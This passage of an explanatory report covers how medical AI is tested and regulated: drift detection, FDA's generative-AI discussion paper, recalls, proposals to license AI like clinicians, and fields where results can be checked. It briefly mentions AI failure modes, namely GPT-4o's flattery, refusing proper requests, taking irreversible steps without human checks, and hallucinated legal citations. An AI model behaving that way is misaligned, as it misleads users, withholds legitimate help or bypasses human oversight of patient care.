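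Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, and accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell from about 87% to 82%. The June version may not have known less, since part of the drop in the first test occurred because it more often failed to follow instructions to reason step by step. But a medical product that relied on such instructions would have got worse. The maker of a product can ask for a fixed version of a model, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this only postpones the change.

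### Detecting drift

Repeating the original tests is the easiest check, because the cases and answers already exist. It also shows which answers changed. Suppose a system gets 20 of 400 cases wrong at release and 32 wrong after an update, with 16 answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Normal variation between runs also changes some answers, but it should do so about equally in both directions, so luck would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. If the tester had used a different set of 400 cases after the update, luck could easily explain the rise from 20 errors to 32.

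*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared, recommends rerunning the tests every night to catch a supplier's unannounced changes. A nightly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so nightly testing needs a stricter threshold. Rerunning the same cases can't detect a change in the patients or a fault the tests never measured, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

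To catch these problems, clinicians have to review a sample of the system's current work. This works well for common errors but is slow for rare ones. Suppose life-threatening errors double from 1 in 1,000 cases to 2 in 1,000. Reviewers would need to check about 8,000 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, even if they recognised every error. At 50 cases a week, that would take about three years. A hospital can shorten this by sampling more heavily from the riskiest cases, such as prescriptions for blood thinners.

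Control charts, which the engineer Walter Shewhart invented for factories in the 1920s, help testers to tell a real change from ordinary variation. The tester plots a rate every week and investigates when it crosses either of two limits:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the usual rate and n is the number of cases per week. If physicians usually overrule 9% of 400 decisions a week, the limits are 4.7% and 13.3%. A jump to 20% would almost certainly show up in the first week, while a rise to 12% would take about five weeks to show up on average. The cumulative sum charts that surgical trainers use are better for detecting small, lasting changes.

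Hospitals can also track figures that don't require anyone to know the right answer, such as alerts per patient or the share of blood results that are missing. Tracking alerts per patient would have quickly revealed the change in Epic's model. But an unusual figure is only a reason to investigate, because the model's accuracy may not have changed.

Accuracy can also decline in a way that a single measure misses. Sharon Davis and colleagues followed models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). Over nine years, the models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A tester who tracked only the AUC would have missed this, and a hospital that gave extra care to everyone above a 20% risk would have treated more and more patients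 unnecessarily.

### Incident reports and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), by Jessica Handley and colleagues, covers 429 such reports about devices with AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI itself, and that 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. The reporting system works better for a pump that stops working than for an AI's wrong answer, which may look like the doctor's mistake. The reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't show how often people used the devices.

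*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Branden Lee and colleagues, examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that testing before release missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed, although companies may also watch new devices more closely.

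Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, but neither had many other AI devices, so this doesn't show that a trial would have prevented the recalls. The American Hospital Association says the FDA cleared more than 96% of AI devices through its 510(k) process (24x7, *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*). That process requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

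These records contain almost no information about language models. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Innolitics disputes this, citing a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses a language model to talk to patients, but it makes treatment decisions using fixed rules. The FDA does not currently oversee general chatbots, which far more people use.

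### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

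The FDA would grade each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts, from giving general information, to telling the user what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision or alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the system only provides information. A system that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

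Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating of advice that tells a patient what to do. The FDA would also count sending too many people to hospital as a harm. Sending too many can lead to unnecessary care, anxiety and a loss of trust, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

The testing would have two parts, which the FDA describes as loosely inspired by the training and evaluation of physicians. The first is benchmarking away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and testers would choose the ones that fit the device's use and risk.

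| Group | Element | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Advising urgent care too late, or when nobody needs it |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving in to manipulation, or refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Confidence and deferral | Sounding certain about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Missing a drug interaction |
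| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Getting a child's dose wrong |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Using language the patient can't follow |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Changing the answer when the user rewords the question |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Doing worse with some accents or dialects |
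| Agentic conduct | Tasks with several steps | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

This list covers much more than MedQA does, but the FDA has not settled how many cases each element needs. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, so doing this for each of the ten elements would take about 3,000, plus more for each subgroup. Pass marks also need care, because a good system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all.

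The second part is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA suggests five methods:

- tests on past cases
- silent running
- consultations with standardised patients
- clinicians' judgments of the system's work on real cases
- prospective studies, including randomised trials

Innolitics presents these as steps of increasing rigour, but a later method can't always replace an earlier one. For example, consultations with actors don't include the late and missing blood results that occur in silent running. The FDA adds that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Skipping the study is reasonable for a tool that drafts routine notes for a doctor to check, but it would be a mistake for a chatbot that tells the public whether to seek care, because Bean's trial found that people using the models did much worse than the models alone.

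When a question has no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". How demanding the median standard is depends on how good the clinicians in the group are. In rural Bihar, for example, a system that matched the median practitioner would not have offered rehydration salts to the child with diarrhoea.

### Finished products and changing models

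The FDA would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This is the right choice because the same document search improved different models by very different amounts in tests of CORA. It also means the device maker is responsible for a model it may not control. The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

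One idea is a confidential file in which the supplier describes its model to the FDA. It could cover where the training data came from, how the model tends to fail in healthcare, and what notice the supplier will give of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission, but would still have to prove that their own products work. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

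The FDA already accepts predetermined change control plans for planned updates. In such a plan, a developer describes future changes and how it will test them, so that it needn't apply again for each one. This works well for a new set of instructions. It is less useful when the supplier replaces the whole model, because the device maker can't describe in advance a change it doesn't know about.

### Less evidence before release, more after

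The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring after release. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It also argues that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with this kind of testing, but its point about later failures is sound.

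Whether the exchange is safe depends on how common and how serious the errors are. Suppose a system makes a dangerous recommendation in 1 of every 500 cases, and clinics use it 10,000 times a week. It will make about 20 a week, for a total of about 160 if monitoring takes eight weeks to reveal the problem. A silent trial of 1,500 cases would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, with no risk to patients. But if the error happens once in 50,000 cases, the silent trial would need 150,000 cases to have the same chance, and monitoring is the only practical way to find it. Monitoring is therefore useful for finding very rare errors and drift, but it is a poor reason to skip a test that could find common errors.

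MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO that already lets companies release products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation expert Lenz (2026) says the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Current rules require a manufacturer to retest when it changes a device's design, but a generative system's performance can drift without a design change.

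Without those powers, the FDA might accept weaker evidence before release and then be unable to require the monitoring meant to make up for it. When the FDA asked in 2025 about monitoring AI devices, the manufacturers' group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules were enough and opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", MedTech Dive reported. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thinks monitoring standards are already too loose. Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening".

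### What developers and doctors told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports grading risk on two scales but wants clearer rules for placing a device on each. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products to fall just inside a lighter category, even if the real risk were the same.

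The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies general, human-like ability. It would prefer to have devices tested on whether they perform particular tasks safely, such as recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. The FDA's proposal already ties the tests to the device's intended use, so the two sides are closer than the dispute over the word suggests. But the Chamber is right that a buyer could infer too much from an official finding that a system is competent.

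Doctors' and hospitals' groups mostly commented on responsibility. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), they want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. But makers can't control how each hospital uses their systems, even though they know those systems best. The German clinic that skipped pupil-dilating drops got far fewer results from IDx-DR than the trial did, and only the clinic could have fixed the problem.

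### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some health policy experts would go further than the FDA and license AI systems to practise. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that the device rules suit narrow tools but fit large language models badly. They would adapt the licensing of advanced practitioners such as nurse practitioners, whose supervision depends on the task. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, says the underlying model would first earn a core licence and then go through an "AI residency".

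Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel (2026) apply the idea to AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Hodges (2026) notes in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* that they present it partly as a response to the shortage of doctors. The Cicero Institute, an advocacy group that wants states to issue the licences, has written a model bill called the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). This table compares these plans with the FDA's, using summaries by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, for the first two.

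| Proposal | First test | Supervised practice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Core licence for the underlying model | "AI residency" | Boards can require fixes, or suspend or revoke the licence |
| Bergman and colleagues | Examinations | A supervised period in clinics | Limited scope, with renewal |
| Cicero Institute | State licence | Provisional licence | Malpractice insurance; patients can ask for human review |
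| FDA | Benchmarks for the finished device | Clinical confirmation | Monitoring in proportion to risk |

The FDA also drew on a 2026 article by Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*. They had argued in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for regulating clinical AI systems more like clinicians, with tests, supervised practice and ongoing quality checks. Patel once led the FDA's digital health work and later joined Google, which develops medical AI.

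These plans would divide authority differently. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a system that does a doctor's work could fall under both. Utah treats its prescribing pilots as the practice of medicine, while Penn LDI argues that Doctronic's system is a device under FDA guidance. State licensing would let states learn from each other's results, but a developer might have to satisfy 50 boards, few of which have staff who can test a language model. A national examination with local supervised practice would avoid much of this duplication.

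### Where the comparison with clinicians fails

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes treating AI as a doctor. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, it answers "Not AI". It wants to keep a clear line between tools that support care and the practice of medicine. Doctors have a financial interest in that line, but there are also practical problems with comparing AI to a doctor.

A medical licence in the United States is so broad that, as far as the licensing board is concerned, a psychiatrist may perform surgery, although hospitals and insurers would refuse to allow it. The board can take this risk because a doctor trains for years and usually knows what not to attempt. Passing the same examinations doesn't show that an AI system would avoid tasks beyond its competence. Rittenberg (2025), in an editorial on the Bressman proposal, compares the errors of generative AI to human lapses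 in knowledge or judgment. Some are similar, but a board can't rely on the similarity. Hospital privileges, which allow a doctor to do particular procedures in a particular hospital, are a better model for licensing AI systems than a general licence. Bergman's limited scope comes close to this.

A licence also belongs to one person, while an AI product keeps changing. If the supplier updates the model four times a year and the product's maker changes the instructions every month, the product could have 16 versions in a year. Software can repeat an examination overnight for each version, but clinics can't repeat a three-month residency 16 times a year. A board would have to decide which changes require a new residency and which require only new tests. Licensing the underlying model, as Bressman and colleagues suggest, reduces the number of examinations, but a product built on a good model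 can still be bad. Products that use a licensed model could skip the basic knowledge tests, as long as each finished product still had to pass its own tests.

Liability is harder to settle. Penn LDI reports that under the Bressman plan, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk tasks and systems with restricted licences. Liability would move to the developer as the system gained autonomy. Holding the supervisor liable seems unfair when the system makes a mistake they were unlikely to notice, like the wrong suggestions that even experienced radiologists followed. It would be fairer to hold the developer liable for faults in the system and the clinic for using it outside the agreed conditions. The Cicero Institute's insurance requirement would help patients get compensation whoever was liable, and would give insurers a financial reason to find out how often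 each system fails.

Withdrawing a licence would also work differently for an AI system than for a doctor. Doctors have a strong reason to be careful because losing their licence means losing their livelihood. A company could release a similar product under another name, so a board would need power over the developer as well as the product. Suspending an AI system could also stop every copy at once. That would protect patients from a shared fault, but clinics that relied on the system would need enough staff to take over its work the same day.

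## Fields in which the result itself can be checked

Examinations, trials and licences test the performer, so that people can rely on work they haven't checked. The alternative is to check each result before using it, as a diner does by adding up the bill. The diner then doesn't need to know whether the waiter is good at arithmetic.

Checking results suits AI systems because the systems change often. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a check catches 95% of its errors, wrong results get through in only 0.25% of cases. To show that a system reached that rate without a check, a tester would need 1,200 cases in a row without an error, and would have to start again after each update. Someone has to test the check too, but only once, as long as new versions don't make errors that are harder to catch.

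How well checking results works in a field depends on how much effort each check takes and how soon an error shows if nobody checks. If checks take little effort, people can check every result. If they take a lot of effort but errors show quickly, an AI system or human expert can at least build a trustworthy record.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics has the most complete checks of any field. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language called Lean. A computer program then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and agreed axioms by fixed rules, which requires no evidence about the author.

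Until recently, mathematicians relied on one another to check proofs. *Historias de la IA* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recalls that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed careful analysis by experts. In 1993, questions from one of them, Nick Katz, exposed a gap that took about a year to close. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has translated the proof into Lean in 11 days. A computer can check all 13 million lines, which are too many for anyone to read.

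The invariant subspace problem was a harder test. A rotation of ordinary space keeps every point of its axis on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

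Reputation had been a poor guide to the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how two respected specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper after a gap was found within days. In 2023 Per Enflo also argued that the answer was yes. Live Science's *A 79-year-old mathematician may have just solved an infinite dimension puzzle* reports that he had already solved two major problems that had been open for more than 40 years. Claude's counterexample shows that Enflo's conclusion was wrong.

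The director of a Spanish mathematics institute told Science Media Centre España that formalisation in Lean guarantees the validity of many recent AI proofs. Lean checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so someone who forgets this can correctly prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

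Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper. The files list some differences between the two, such as a weaker kind of limit in the construction and an extra factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) examined the definitions behind the formal statement and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians have known of counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces since the 1980s. If the statement had covered only Banach spaces in general, the computer would have accepted a valid proof of an old result.

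The auditors also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and confirmed that the proof then failed. Three separately written checkers accepted the original proof, and one of them rejected a version that lacked a necessary axiom. Testers could plant errors among a doctor's cases as a similar control.

A reliable check also makes an unreliable system useful. If a system proves a theorem in only one attempt in 1,000, then 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a valid proof, and the checker will find it. The system doesn't need the competence expected of a doctor, who can't try 5,000 treatments on a patient and keep the one that worked.

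### Legal research

Some parts of a legal answer are easy to check. Anyone with access to a database of court decisions can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists, but this only helps if someone does it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, which the other side's lawyers had been unable to find. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since catalogued hundreds of cases with similar problems.

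It takes longer to check whether a real case supports the claim attached to it, because someone has to read the decision and find out whether a later court overturned it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested the legal AI tools available in 2024 on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. A program that only checked whether each case existed would have passed many of these answers. The dermatologists who trusted CORA's citations faced the same problem.

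Later evaluations are more favourable. In October 2025 Vals AI tested three other legal AI tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on about 200 questions of US law. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Vals AI didn't test Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so the results don't show how much those tools had improved. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, found that law students using a tool that searched legal sources produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Students using a general reasoning model produced more.

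Legal advice is much harder to check than a citation. A missed filing deadline shows within weeks, but a badly worded will may cause no trouble until the client dies. Many disputes also settle before a judge rules, so a lawyer who advised a client to accept an offer may never learn whether the client would have won. A law firm can check every citation an AI system produces, but it has to judge the system's advice mostly by the opinions of experienced lawyers.

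### Driving records

A passenger in a self-driving car can't check a decision to brake before the car brakes. People therefore have to verify the driving system rather than each decision. They can do this with a long record of objective outcomes, because serious driving errors tend to show at once and a crash leaves evidence that doesn't depend on an expert's opinion.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest published record of this kind. The company's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Fortune* reported in November that the analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

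The main difficulty is deciding what to compare Waymo with. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used police-reported crashes and matched the vehicle types, road types and locations to Waymo's. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that people don't report every crash, which makes human drivers look safer than they are and would understate Waymo's advantage. Missing reports matter less for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. Over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 13 of these, compared with an estimated 78 for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's count, the reduction was between about 71% and 91%.

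Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check part of it. An earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, used crash counts from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. It covered 7.1 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three in total. Three crashes were enough to show an advantage only because human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance.

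Deaths are much rarer, so the record must be much longer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used the rule of three to calculate that a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was below the human rate, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars. Even one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

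The record also mixes many versions of the software, but this matters less as the fleet grows, because Waymo can now test recent versions separately. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* gives its total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the cars drove about another 100 million in the next six months. The comparison still provides no evidence about motorways, because the human benchmarks on Waymo's safety page are for surface streets.

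### Research proposals

Some work is hard to check and takes a long time to show results. A proposal for AI safety research may concern risks from systems that don't exist yet, and a good idea can fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Researchers therefore get the kind of slow, unclear feedback that Kahneman and Klein warn about.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models judge such proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

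At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher made after discussion and with strong reported confidence. The final test kept 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer, and other researchers were estimated to agree with it 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

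The 77% is uncertain. For many pairs of proposals, no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues had to compare one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. Where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 pairs. The raters also had only 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

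Some of the models' faults are clear even without a correct answer. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, even though the order can't affect which proposal is better. But when a model consistently disagrees with the researchers, the test can't show which of them is right. The same problem is less severe with medical graders, who disagree less.

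Testers could settle some of these disagreements by running the proposed experiment, if it finishes quickly, and seeing whether the model or the researchers judged the proposal more accurately. They can't do this for a proposal about risks from systems that don't exist yet.

### Medical tasks on the same scales

Medicine includes tasks as easy to check as a citation and others as hard to check as a research proposal.

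| Task | Checking one result | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a dose | Seconds, by a separate calculation | Often within hours of the dose |
| Citing a guideline or drug interaction | Minutes, by looking it up | Days to months, if ever |
| Finding a fracture on a scan | A second reader or another scan | Days to weeks |
| Diagnosing cancer | A biopsy | Weeks for a false alarm, perhaps years for a miss |
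| Taking a history | Someone has to take it again | Possibly never |
| Choosing a treatment | No direct check | Often unclear in any one patient |
| Long-term prognosis | No check in advance | Years, and only across many patients |

A hospital can check the first two kinds of result every time, and software can do most of the checking. If a child weighs 14 kg and the dose of paracetamol is 15 mg per kilogram, the answer is 210 mg, whichever system calculated it. As with a formal proof, a correct calculation can start from a wrong input. If a nurse enters the child's weight in pounds, as 31, the calculated dose will be 465 mg, more than twice the correct dose. The weight therefore has to be checked by a person or against a second record.

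Diagnoses can be partly checked. A hospital can check each cancer the AI system suspects with a biopsy before treatment starts, but to learn how often the system misses cancers, it needs a study that follows up the patients the system cleared.

The last three tasks require evidence about the performer. A supervisor who reads a finished history can't see which questions the system failed to ask. A patient who recovers after an antibiotic might have recovered without it, so only a comparison between groups can show whether the system chooses treatments well. Prognosis is harder still, because a forecast of a 30% chance of dying within five years is compatible with either outcome. Testers therefore have to check the system's calibration across many patients.

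A single answer often combines several of these tasks. When a chatbot recommends a blood thinner, software can check the dose and the interactions with the patient's other drugs every time, whichever version of the chatbot produced the answer. But to judge whether the chatbot is right that this patient should take a blood thinner at all, the hospital needs evidence of how well it has chosen treatments for other patients.
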